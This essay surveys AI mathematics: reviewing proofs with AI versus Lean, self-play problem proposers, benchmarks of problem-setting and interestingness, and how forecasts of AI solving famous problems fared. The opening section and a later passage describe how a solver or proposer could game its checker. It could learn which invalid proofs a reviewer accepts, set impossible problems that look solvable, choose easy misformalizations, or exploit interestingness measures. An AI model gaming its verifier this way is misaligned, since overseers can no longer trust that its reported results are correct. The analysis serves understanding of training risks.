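Suppose a reviewer accepts every correct proof and 2% of incorrect ones. If the solver is right half the time, 98% of its accepted proofs are correct, so it gets excellent feedback. If it is right only 1% of the time, 34% of its accepted proofs are correct. If the solver then learns which kinds of incorrect proof get past the reviewer, and the reviewer starts accepting 20% of them, that share falls to 5%. The reviewer hasn't changed, but the error rate measured on the original proofs no longer applies to the new ones.

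A proposer can make matters worse by learning to write problems for which the reviewer accepts invalid proofs. If the reviewer accepts one attempt in eight on an impossible problem, that problem looks difficult but solvable, and Absolute Zero's formula would give the proposer a reward of 0.875 out of a possible 1 for writing it.

A laboratory can retrain the reviewer on bluffs that people catch, but this becomes harder once people can't follow the proofs. Lean rejects a proof with a missing step, however convincing it sounds. But if the solver also writes the formal statement, it could choose an easy misformalization such as 1³ + 1³ − 2³ = 0, which is true in Lean's natural numbers because subtraction there stops at zero. The statement therefore has to be set before the solver starts, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. A proposer that writes directly in Lean avoids this problem because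 there is no earlier claim to misrepresent.

### Does training past human level need Lean?

Jacob Hilton and a commenter disagreed about this in 2025, in the replies to *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*. The commenter preferred to have AI review informal proofs, and pointed out that a model that can judge them reliably can also search through huge numbers of them without formalizing any. Part of that ability might come from training with formal proofs. A method that worked for mathematics might also work in software engineering and other fields where checking is fairly easy.

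Hilton answered that machine learning is, by default, less robust than people are. Mathematicians also rely on reading each other's arguments, but they don't adjust their writing over millions of attempts to match what a particular reader will accept. Hilton also observed that AI was already better than most mathematicians at using formal proof systems, so it would be natural for models to use them more.

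Events in 2026 have strengthened Hilton's practical case. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. According to Hales, Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days. Translation is still expensive, though, and most of the October papers came out without a certificate. Training runs also produce far more proofs than any set of papers contains, so translating every attempt would cost much more.

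The October release also gives some support to informal review. OpenAI's model wrote hundreds of papers in ordinary language, and where a Lean proof of the main theorem exists, the claim has held up. But OpenAI hasn't said whether Lean checked any answers during training, so we can't tell whether informal review alone was enough. It may well be best to use an AI reviewer for most attempts and Lean for a sample of them. Proofs that the reviewer approved but that failed in Lean could then help retrain the reviewer, though the laboratory would first need to separate out failures caused only by a faulty translation into Lean.

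Lean still can't check whether a statement matches its intended meaning, and many mathematicians expect people to keep doing this. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, doubts this and sees no reason why models won't learn to do it effectively. That seems plausible, since a model can test a definition on familiar cases, as anyone can test subtraction on 2 and 3. Several models can also write the formal statement separately, and Lean can then check proofs that their versions are equivalent. The models could still all share a misreading, so statements written by people who know the subject would remain a useful comparison, at least until models have a long record of getting this right.

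Litt is more worried about the ideas inside proofs. Some formalizations already differ from the English text in ways readers may not notice, and translating formal proofs back into readable mathematics is slow and expensive. Mathematicians might then be able to trust the statements of past theorems without knowing which arguments to build on.

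## Can models tell which problems and theories are worth pursuing?

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true, but it can't check whether the theorem matters. For example, a proposer could endlessly write theorems of the form "the number of primes below N leaves remainder r when divided by 7". For each N, exactly one value of r makes the statement true, and finding it takes more work as N grows, so the proposer could adjust N to reach any level of difficulty. Lean would accept the proofs, and the proposer would earn a reward based on difficulty, but no mathematician would want to read the theorems. A filter for near-copies could block this family, but there are endlessly many others.

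### Models that set problems for each other

The most direct test of models as proposers is *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, April 2026), a contest in which 19 entrants wrote problems for one another. Some models were entered at both high and low reasoning effort. *MathDuels* takes its idea from a 1535 duel in which Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior set each other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's.

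Each entrant wrote 30 problems, spread evenly over six areas of mathematics, in three steps.

1. Given an area, the model writes a prompt for itself about how to set a hard problem there.
2. It follows that prompt and writes a problem whose answer is a single expression, together with the answer.
3. It rewrites the problem so that solving it takes deeper reasoning.

The extra steps made the problems much harder. In a separate test with the four strongest proposers, solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the proposer wrote them in one go, 9.5% when it wrote its own prompt first, and 25.0% with all three steps. Letting the solvers run code lowered the last figure only to 21.1%, so most of the difficulty didn't come from long calculations.

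Every other entrant then attempts each problem. If any answer differs from the proposer's, an outside verifier, GPT-5.4-high, checks that the problem has one definite answer and picks the correct answer from those submitted. It discarded 11 of the 570 problems. It can also overrule the proposer. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 set a sound problem in functional analysis but gave the wrong answer, while 15 of 17 solvers found the correct answer, 1/π.

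GPT-5.4-high was both a verifier and a contestant, which is a weakness in the design. When Xu and colleagues repeated the verification of 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two verifiers agreed on whether to keep a problem 97.5% of the time, and almost always chose the same answer. This check has the same weakness, because Gemini was also a contestant.

The ratings come from the Rasch model, which psychologists use to score exams. If a solver has ability s and a problem has difficulty d, the chance of a correct answer is

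P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − d))).

The researchers estimated all the solvers' abilities and the problems' difficulties together from 10,062 results, then converted them to a scale like the one for chess ratings. A solver rated 400 points above a problem has a 91% chance of solving it. A model's proposer rating is the average difficulty of the problems it proposes.

| Entrant | Solver rating | Solver rank | Proposer rating | Proposer rank |
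|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-high | 2268 | 1 | 1473 | 2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-high | 2214 | 2 | 1624 | 1 |
| Grok-4.20-high | 1950 | 7 | 1020 | 19 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-low | 1264 | 19 | 1226 | 8 |

The two skills come apart, but only partly. Across all 19 entrants, the correlation between the published ratings is about 0.60, and it rises to about 0.73 without Gemini-3-Flash-low, the worst solver. With 30 problems each, the order in the middle of the table is also uncertain. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, and stronger models may well set harder problems. In this contest, 27.6% of the problems from the two newest models defeated at least one of the three best earlier solvers, compared with 8.0% of the problems from everyone else. (The first figure covers 275 problems, although each model wrote only 30 in the main run.)

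### Why a hard problem may be a poor question

One of the best problems from Gemini-3.1-Pro-high is to count the groups of order 2024 whose elements of odd order all lie in the commutator subgroup. The answer is 15, and only eight models found it. Solving the problem takes insight into how such groups are built, but the answer has no obvious use.

The question of whether there are infinitely many primes would get a very low difficulty rating because every entrant would answer it correctly, yet mathematicians have been building on the answer for more than two thousand years. The contest could not have included the unit distance problem in April, because nobody knew the answer.

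The contest also favours problems that hide their structure. GPT-5.2-high wrote an intimidating topology problem that 17 models solved, because the wording suggested the right method. Only 11 solved the same model's two-sentence puzzle about colouring the corners of a 12-sided polygon. Examiners have good reason to hide the method, but research questions are often valuable because they reveal hidden structure. MathDuels measures how well a model sets exams. That skill is useful for training a solver, but it is different from knowing what is worth studying.

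### The case that proof is only one part

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord places proof in a series of tasks that machines have taken over. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which computers now do, and software such as Mathematica has since automated much of algebra. Ord argues that even if AI takes over proof completely, the deeper work of asking the right questions and opening new fields will remain.

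There are far too many possible mathematical questions to examine one by one. A line of 80 symbols, each chosen from ten, can be written in 10⁸⁰ ways. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would get through about 3 × 10²⁷ before the last stars burn out, which is only enough to cover lines of 27 symbols. So even a mathematician who could prove anything and recognise a good question on sight would need a way to find good questions while skipping nearly all the bad ones.

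This rules out listing every statement, but language models instead write statements that resemble the mathematics they have read. Dong and Ma's proposer, for instance, found plenty of statements that its solver could prove. Ord allows that models might have acquired a sense for important questions as a by-product of training on mathematical texts, but sees no reason to expect it, because there is no good benchmark for the skill and therefore no good reward to train it with.

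Ord also tries to measure how much of a theorem is already in the question. If a yes-or-no question takes 200 bits to write down, the theorem that answers it contains just one bit more. But this measure includes only the length of the statement, not the work of finding a proof, which may run to thousands of pages. It also rates a pointless question as highly as a deep one of the same length.

The historical argument seems stronger. Probability theory gave people a new way to ask about chance, and nothing prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing it. Ord thinks Euclid could have grasped the main ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry from an afternoon of drawings in the sand, yet those ideas took another two thousand years to appear. If he is right, a lack of proving power didn't cause the delay, and greatly increasing that power might not produce the next idea of that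 kind.

Ord concludes that there is "very little evidence either way" about whether models can find good questions, and that AI might take over this work too, perhaps quickly. The essay appeared in August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, but those proofs add little evidence, since people had posed both problems long before.

### A concept that took a century to prove its worth

In the 1500s, Italian mathematicians found formulas for solving equations of degree three and four, and later mathematicians spent centuries looking for a formula for degree five. *Grant Sanderson* (2026), a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the maker of the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, covers what happened next.

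Joseph-Louis Lagrange did not solve the problem of degree-five equations, but in the 1700s he found the right way to look at it when he noticed that the known formulas for solving equations depend on symmetry. For example, the 24 ways to rearrange the four letters in (a + b)(c + d) produce only three different expressions, which makes it possible to reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To reduce an equation of degree five in the same way, Lagrange needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four forms, but none exists.

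About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for equations of degree five. Évariste Galois then worked out a much more general account of the symmetries behind such equations. The French academy rejected his papers, which were incomplete and hard to follow. He died at 20, and it took decades for Joseph Liouville to recognise the value of his notes and for Camille Jordan to turn the ideas into something like modern group theory. Physicists eventually used group theory to predict the existence of quarks.

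A reward for solving open problems would have gone to Abel, who had already settled the famous question, and Galois would have received very little. The expert reviewers of the day also rejected Galois's work. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, calls this a verification loop a hundred years long. Sanderson agrees that it would be very hard to build into training, and doubts that anyone will ever be able to score the ability to make good conjectures. He expects to recognize that ability when mathematicians start saying that a model helped them decide what their field should study.

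We can't tell from one famous case how long it has to take to learn whether a new concept is useful. Much of the delay in that case came from rejected papers and early deaths, and a large group of models could test a concept on thousands of problems in a week. Those tests would show whether the concept shortens proofs people already want, but they wouldn't reveal its uses in a science that doesn't exist yet.

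Bessis thinks the value of mathematics lies in its concepts and the understanding they bring. He describes a theorem of his own that was easy to state and prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the language to express it. One of those definitions later helped him solve a well-known conjecture, and his reputation came from solving the conjecture rather than from the definition. Bessis thinks this way of giving credit worked because proofs were so hard for people that solving a big problem was good evidence of a new idea. With AI, a solution is no longer good evidence of one. In spring 2026, he imagined a laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could understand. The actual Lean proof, produced that November, was more than eight times as long.

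Two other details in his essay blur the division between proving and understanding. Bessis found that his most original concept was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics, and he suspects a good language model could have spotted the similarity first. He also quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who says nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought, because only the right problems show where a new concept is needed. If Scholze is right, systems that work through thousands of problems will at least come across many places where a new definition would help.

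### What the famous proofs did without

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reverses the emphasis of Ord's observation, pointing out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is a good reply to anyone who thought that solving great problems would require great taste. But it doesn't answer Ord, and Patel accepts that inventing group theory matters far more than settling the unit distance problem.

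Models have been working through a stock of problems that people built up over centuries. If models can't add good problems of their own, progress will again be limited by how many problems people can supply, which is the limit self-play was supposed to remove.

### Can a formula measure interest?

Models might learn taste by being rewarded for finding small concepts that explain a lot, as Sanderson suggests. Several researchers have tried to make this idea precise. Bengio and Malkin (2024), in *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician*, propose that a new theorem is useful to the extent that adding it to the known ones shortens the description of everything provable. By this measure, joining a hundred known theorems with "and" gains nothing, because the result is about as long as the hundred separately. No person has to label theorems as interesting, but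 the measure is hard to apply because nobody has a list of everything provable.

Proofs that already exist are easier to work with. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) measures how much repetition they contain. If a proof has size S when written out in full and only D distinct parts, the available compression is

χ = log₂(S / D).

A proof with 1,024 steps and 32 distinct parts has χ = 5. Mathlib's human contributors captured 73% of the compression available in their proofs. AI-written proofs had two to four times as much available, so well-chosen lemmas could remove far more repetition from them. *Generating Theorems by Generating Proof Structures* (2026) describes finding such lemmas automatically by generating a large set of proofs, storing each repeated part once, and proposing those parts as lemmas. This method detects only repetition, so it misses ideas that replace a long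 argument with a completely different short one.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tested whether such measures match human judgment by comparing them with the theorems that mathematicians had singled out in Mathlib. These theorems were marked as main results in a file's documentation, appeared on lists such as "100 theorems", or had names. The table shows how often each measure ranked a singled-out theorem above another from the same field; guessing would give 50%.

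| Measure | Marked as main result (%) | On a list (%) | Named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 68.5 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 72.5 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| Use in later proofs | 58.1 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| All features known once the theorem is proved | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.0 |
| Language model that sees the statement | 75.9 | 81.4 | 76.7 |
| Those features plus the language model | 81.3 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

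No single measure is good enough. For example, a routine calculation can have a short statement and a long proof, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. The measures do surprisingly well in combination. Reuse was the weakest and added nothing to the others, even though it seems like a natural sign of value. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) had left open whether interesting theorems rest on shallow lemmas or on tall stacks of earlier concepts. In these results, the interesting theorems in Mathlib tend to rest on tall stacks.

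Citations are harder to predict. Gangloff tested whether it was possible to predict which results in each of 4,244 papers would later be cited. A ranking based on features of the results placed a cited result above an uncited one only 57% of the time, and a language model did so 59% of the time.

Two further tests are less encouraging for a proposer. In one, a language model wrote dull variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the original in 33% of cases, compared with 21% by chance. This small advantage did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of variant. A proposer constantly has to make this sort of choice, since every idea can be stated in many ways.

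In the other test, ranking definitions by features of their form put the important ones higher 61% of the time, and ranking them by later use did so 68% of the time. A definition's form did not predict its later use. This fits the story of Galois. Mathematicians can often see that a theorem is good once they have the proof, but the value of a concept depends on what people later do with it.

Even the good results come from a library in which someone had already judged every theorem worth including. A proposer's output would contain far more rubbish. Training could also teach the proposer to exploit the measure. If a system rewarded long proofs that draw on several fields, the proposer could learn to join unrelated facts together, much as the proposer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment learned to write long lists of alternatives.

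### Models as judges and as theory builders

Instead of using a formula, a proposer can ask a language model which problems are interesting, but models may confuse interest with difficulty. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) had 63 people with college mathematics and 12 models rate how interesting and how difficult competition problems were. The models' average ratings of interest were often close to the human averages. But difficulty accounted for about 47% of the variation in a typical person's ratings of interest, compared with 90% or more for the reasoning models. A proposer that relied on such a model's judgment would again be rewarded for difficulty.

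People liked some of the models' own problems after the researchers removed the invalid ones. Problems from three models averaged between 59 and 63 out of 100 for interest. But the models were poor at predicting which of these problems people would like, and even the best model's judgments had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings. The study used school competition problems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about models' research taste today.

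Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, let a program invent definitions. The program starts with a few basic concepts and combines them by fixed rules. For example, from "y equals x times z" it can form "there is some z for which y equals x times z", which means "x divides y". It uses a scoring function to choose which concepts to develop next. The researchers had a language model write and improve these scoring functions, and kept those that led the program to rediscover the most items from a list of 180 taken from a number theory textbook.

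Starting from simple arithmetic, the program found an average of 4.4 items on the textbook's list per one-minute run when it chose at random. It found 8.6 with the best hand-written rule, which favours concepts that take few steps to build, and about 24 with the best learned functions. It reached powers and prime numbers, but it rarely found the textbook's conjectures and spent much of its time on empty statements about equality. This shows that a system can learn which directions are useful to explore, but the textbook determined what counted as useful, and no such list exists for a field that nobody has founded.

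### Who decides what mathematics is for

All of these experiments treat human taste as something to predict. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that people should also exercise that taste. He argues that almost every true theorem is useless in practice, so a theorem is important because people decide to value it. In his view, mathematicians should change what they reward when proofs become easy to produce. He compares this to appraisers lowering the price of gold after someone invents alchemy, which nobody would call cheating.

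Braverman's claim that "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*" is about who has the authority to choose, not whether AI has taste. Braverman also says that mathematicians should not try to stay ahead of AI even at proposing good questions, and that they can use it to explore and evaluate ideas. The claim would hold even if a model predicted a mathematician's choices perfectly or suggested better questions than any person, so it is not evidence that people will remain better at asking questions. A model that founded an important new field would overturn Ord's argument, but not Braverman's.

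Sanderson's view is between the two. He thinks mathematicians may become like museum curators, guiding others through more ideas than anyone could explore. He predicts that people would still want a human guide even if a model were better at it, though he could be wrong about that.

Even if people have the authority to choose which problems to pursue, they could accept whatever a model recommends, particularly if they no longer understand the alternatives. Braverman answers that the community's judgment is credible only while plenty of people still do mathematics themselves.

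## When did forecasters expect superhuman mathematics, and how did they do?

Most forecasters expected AI to solve famous problems in mathematics later than it did, in some cases by decades. Forecasts that AI would "surpass mathematicians" are harder to score, because few forecasters said which tasks they meant.

Scoring forecasts in December 2026 also introduces a bias. We can already see the error if someone predicted an event for 2035 and it happened in 2026, but we can't yet tell whether an event predicted for 2028 will fail to happen. The record so far may therefore overstate how much forecasters as a group tend to predict events too late.

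### Mathematicians' estimates

In 2000 Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields medallist, described three stages in computers' role in mathematics in his essay "Rough structure and classification", which the blog A Medley of Potpourri (2020) summarises. In the first, already under way, computers only did boring calculations. In the second, which he expected soon, databases of concepts and proof methods would make them very helpful but unthreatening. In the third, which he expected within a century, they would be better than people at proving theorems.

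They took about a quarter of that time, so the forecast was right, though too loose to help much with planning. Unlike in the forecast, the successful models started from ordinary text rather than databases of proof methods. Gowers later tried another approach, studying how people solve problems, which he hoped would let computers do what mathematicians do (G-Research, *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers*, 2023).

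In late 2024, Epoch AI interviewed Gowers, his fellow Fields medallists Terence Tao and Richard Borcherds, and the Olympiad expert Evan Chen. All four thought AI could in principle automate mathematical research. Borcherds guessed that it would overtake people at research in "about ten years or so", or around 2034. Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three or four years, though he thought a "Manhattan project" might fully automate research within a decade.

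Less than two years later, single agents were solving open problems from single prompts. If research means proving a statement that someone else has chosen, Tao was wrong and Borcherds's predicted date was about eight years too late, but if it includes choosing the question, neither forecast has been settled.

Progress also came in an unexpected order. Chen thought language models would be "really, really good" at producing conjectures, because they can look for connections across the whole literature. Tao thought that in about five years, mathematicians might explain a proof to an assistant that would help formalize it. Models were formalizing major results within two years, but there is still little evidence that they pose good research questions.

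The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made the opposite error and expected progress too soon. In March 2023 he suggested that AI might be able to write a passable PhD dissertation within a couple of years, and a computer scientist in the audience held him to a deadline of March 2025. Häggström acknowledges in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that the deadline passed without one. In May 2026 Gowers reported that GPT-5.5 Pro had taken less than two hours to produce a result worth a reasonable chapter of a thesis. Häggström considers this very close to what he had suggested, which would make his forecast about a year too early. His best guess now is that sometime between November 2026 and May 2027, any mathematics PhD student will become able to produce a perfectly good thesis in a week.

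The closest early forecast of the Riemann proof came from Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. A clip from a 2024 interview circulated under the title *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, with the added forecast that the Riemann hypothesis might follow by 2029. Both results came in 2026, and the Riemann proof was a collaboration. But founders have a commercial reason to be optimistic, and saying that something "may" happen is a weak prediction.

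### Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, has left an unusually detailed record of changing his mind. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030:

- AI can write number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, published in 2025;
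- it does the research on its own, without detailed mathematical guidance;
- each paper needs no more than $100,000 of computing.

Litt is the judge. The ability has to be repeatable, but he said a single achievement as large as an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis should also count. Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, so Litt would break even on average if he had a 25% chance of losing.

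That July, after AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This was 16 months before AI produced the proof.

On an Epoch AI podcast in January 2026, Litt still put his chance of losing the bet at around 25%, or perhaps a little higher. He thought there was about a 15% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved within ten years. He also predicted that AI working alone would solve none of the Millennium problems in that time, and expected that people and AI between them would solve at most one.

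By February Litt had changed his mind, writing "I now expect to lose this bet" in a statement that Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces. In April, traders on the prediction site Manifold gave Besiroglu's side a 63% chance. Litt conceded in early August, just after OpenAI published its ten results. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* quotes him as saying that the event they had bet on "still has not happened", but that he expected it very soon.

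Besiroglu has therefore won by concession. The October release may also have met the actual terms, because it included a paper on Hilbert's question about polynomial equations, and almost all of its results came from single agents. Litt decides whether that paper is good enough. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify for the exception for a single great achievement, because Alpöge guided the search.

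Litt's ten-year forecasts failed within a year. OpenAI's agents solved the official Navier–Stokes problem eight months after the podcast, and the Riemann proof followed two months later. Two solved problems are more than Litt expected from people and AI together, even if OpenAI's staff helped the agents too much for the first result to count as autonomous.

He did better at predicting what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would look like. He expected it to resemble André Weil's proof of a similar statement about curves, if someone could make the same steps work for whole numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge describing the new proof as a descendant of Stepanov's argument, which is another way to prove the statement about curves.

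### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

Prediction sites asked more precise questions, but the answers were not much better. Metaculus combines probabilities from its users. Its question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will solve a Millennium problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025, the median answer was December 2033, with a 39% chance before 2030. By June 2026, the median had moved to December 2035 and the chance before 2030 had fallen to about 27%, even though models had won Olympiad gold and disproved the unit-distance conjecture in between. Only 14 people had answered by the first date and 17 by the second, so a few new users could account for the change.

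Manifold's users trade with play money. Their forecasts below come from *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* and *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* The outcome column gives the month in which someone announced a solution.

| Event | Site and date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
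|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem in 2025–2029 | Manifold, July 2025 | 31% | September 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2035 | Manifold, February 2026 | 50% | September 2026 |
| Anyone solves the next Millennium problem | Metaculus, November 2025 | September 2031 | September 2026 |
| Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis | Metaculus, November 2025 | December 2059 | November 2026 |
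| Anyone proves the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 | Manifold, February 2026 | 25% | November 2026 |

The Manifold traders who expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2028 were at least right that it would come from people and AI working together. They gave that outcome a 20% chance, compared with 3% for AI alone and under 2% for people alone.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 31% forecast scores 0.48. The 25% forecast for the Riemann hypothesis scores 0.56, as do Litt's original odds if we accept his concession. These scores are poor, but they mostly reflect the same mistake of underestimating how fast AI would improve in 2026.

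Some forecasts were right but easy. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance of this happening by July 2025. No AI system solved one by then, so the forecast's Brier score is nearly perfect, but the forecast did not help anticipate what happened the next year.

Forecasts were still far off in the last months before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. That was a fair account of Anthropic's paper on the zeta function, but the full proof came three months later. Alberto Romero guessed that same August that a later model would prove the hypothesis in 2027, and quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the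 company had tried other major problems without success. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and around 2035 just before the announcement. He points out that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance when someone asked it about a 40-day window.

Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, traders had raised their estimate of the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

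A question can also remain open after the event it is about has happened. Both the Metaculus question about independent AI and the Manifold question about the Riemann hypothesis require publication in a journal. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released no formal paper with the Lean proof. If no journal publishes a version in time, the Manifold question could resolve as "No proof".

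### Forecasts that rest on self-play

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern neural networks, predicted in late May 2026 that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, Hinton sees mathematics as a closed system, in which AI can make conjectures, test them and learn from its failures without new human data. He compares this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated experts and then far surpassed them by generating its own training data.

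He also described a way to learn without a proposer. Suppose a model reasons from some of its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another belief. Something must be wrong, and the model can be trained to remove the contradiction without any new data. But a contradiction doesn't show which belief is false, so the model could drop the true belief and keep the false one, as with majority voting.

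Models were ahead of people at proving given statements within six months, which is consistent with Hinton's forecast. This is very weak evidence about whether his explanation is right, because OpenAI hasn't said whether its models trained on problems that a model wrote. The comparison with Go also fits proving theorems better than choosing which ones to prove.

An undated essay, *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, makes a similar forecast. Its author would be "quite surprised" if superhuman AI mathematicians took more than ten years, and expects mathematics to come before other sciences because it allows "almost unlimited self-play". The essay leaves "superhuman" undefined, arguing that AI will go from meeting any reasonable definition to being obviously superhuman within a year or two. If we count the October 2026 release as meeting a reasonable definition, we can test this by checking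 whether models are clearly better than people at posing problems and building theories by about October 2028.

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Jacob Hilton calls vastly superhuman mathematics "a serious possibility" within four to eight years (2029 to 2033), but gives no probability. No model had met Hilton's standard of doing ten years' work in hours by December 2026, so the forecast is still open.

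The forecast will also be hard to score, because Hilton deliberately excluded the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. That is now happening. Patel cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. If vastly superhuman mathematics arrives before 2029, Hilton could reasonably say that the forecast assumed no such speedup.

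Hilton also thought progress might slow down for a while as models outgrew problems with known answers, but was not confident that it would. No slowdown was visible in 2026. The laboratories may have found a good way to generate problems, as Hilton expected they would need to, or human material may have lasted longer than Hilton thought.

The clearest example of a forecast with the right date but a partly wrong mechanism is a scenario without self-play, published by the writer L Rudolf L in February 2025 and quoted by one of Hilton's commenters. In it, Google DeepMind solves a Millennium problem in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely with AI, by searching through possible proofs with a huge amount of computing and some tricks specific to the field. The year and the amount of computing were right, but the company was OpenAI, and it used thousands of general-purpose agents that sent each other messages.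 In the scenario, wider progress comes from reinforcement learning on proofs that a computer can check, which is plausible but unconfirmed for the 2026 models.

### Why so many forecasts were late

One mistake was to judge how far AI had to go from contests to research by how long each takes people. In 2025 Litt pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend an average of 1.5 hours on each problem, while good research takes months or years. In January 2026 he put the open problems that AI had solved at about the level of an easy or middling Olympiad problem, so by that measure research still looked far away. But in October, OpenAI's model took an average of only about three hours per published result.

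Litt's remarks in January help to explain this. He doubted that the time a problem takes people is a good measure of its difficulty, and said that many research problems are unsolved mainly because hardly anyone has worked on them. For some, perhaps ten people in the world understand the question. A model that has read the literature of every field and can work on thousands of problems at once is well suited to such problems. This reasoning was a better guide to the October release than any comparison with the Olympiad.

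Another mistake was to treat creativity as a separate barrier models had to pass before they could prove important theorems. Litt said in January that models had not yet solved problems that required creativity. He also suspected that a new technique might just be a hundred old ideas put together over a long time, and agreed that the two views were in tension. In August he told Be Giant that the models had picked up some of the missing skills more easily than he expected and did not need others. Their superhuman knowledge made up for the skills they still lacked.

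Borcherds had warned against this kind of mistake in 2024. He recalled strong chess players who had said, 20 or 30 years earlier, that computers would never understand certain things about chess and would soon hit a wall, but the computers never hit one. Still, creativity may matter more for other parts of mathematics. In January, Litt listed the signs he was waiting for, including an interesting new definition, a good new question and a new theory. In September, Li and Litt (2026), in *Daniel Litt*, still described finding the right questions and building theories as weaknesses.

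Vague definitions made the other errors worse. One of Hilton's commenters offered to bet, at about even odds, that superhuman AI mathematicians would exist by the end of 2026. Without a definition, both sides could now claim to have won. Litt's bet was carefully worded, but it didn't measure whether AI would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians, which is what he and Besiroglu wanted to know. Litt had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now says this is "definitely not true", because the models' best work covers only a small part of what mathematicians do.

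### What mathematics predicts about other work

Hilton expects a period of several years when AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. AI had improved more slowly at tasks such as running a small business, where success is hard to measure. Learning these tasks may require expensive feedback from the real world over long periods, and Hilton thinks collecting it could plausibly take two to five years or more. Hilton also extrapolates that AI companies' revenue, about 0.01% of world GDP in 2025, would reach only 1% by 2033 if it grew tenfold every four years.

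Dwarkesh Patel sees mathematics as a preview of what will happen to AI research. Early in 2026, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

In Patel's view, mathematicians want understanding as well as solved problems, while AI companies mainly want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. Models are already good at trying many approaches and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and Patel thinks most progress in AI comes from doing this. One example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

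Patel's evidence that AI is already speeding up research varies in quality. At OpenAI, the researchers who use AI most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026, but these figures don't measure how much it helps. METR's finding is better evidence, but it covers only well-defined tasks at one company.

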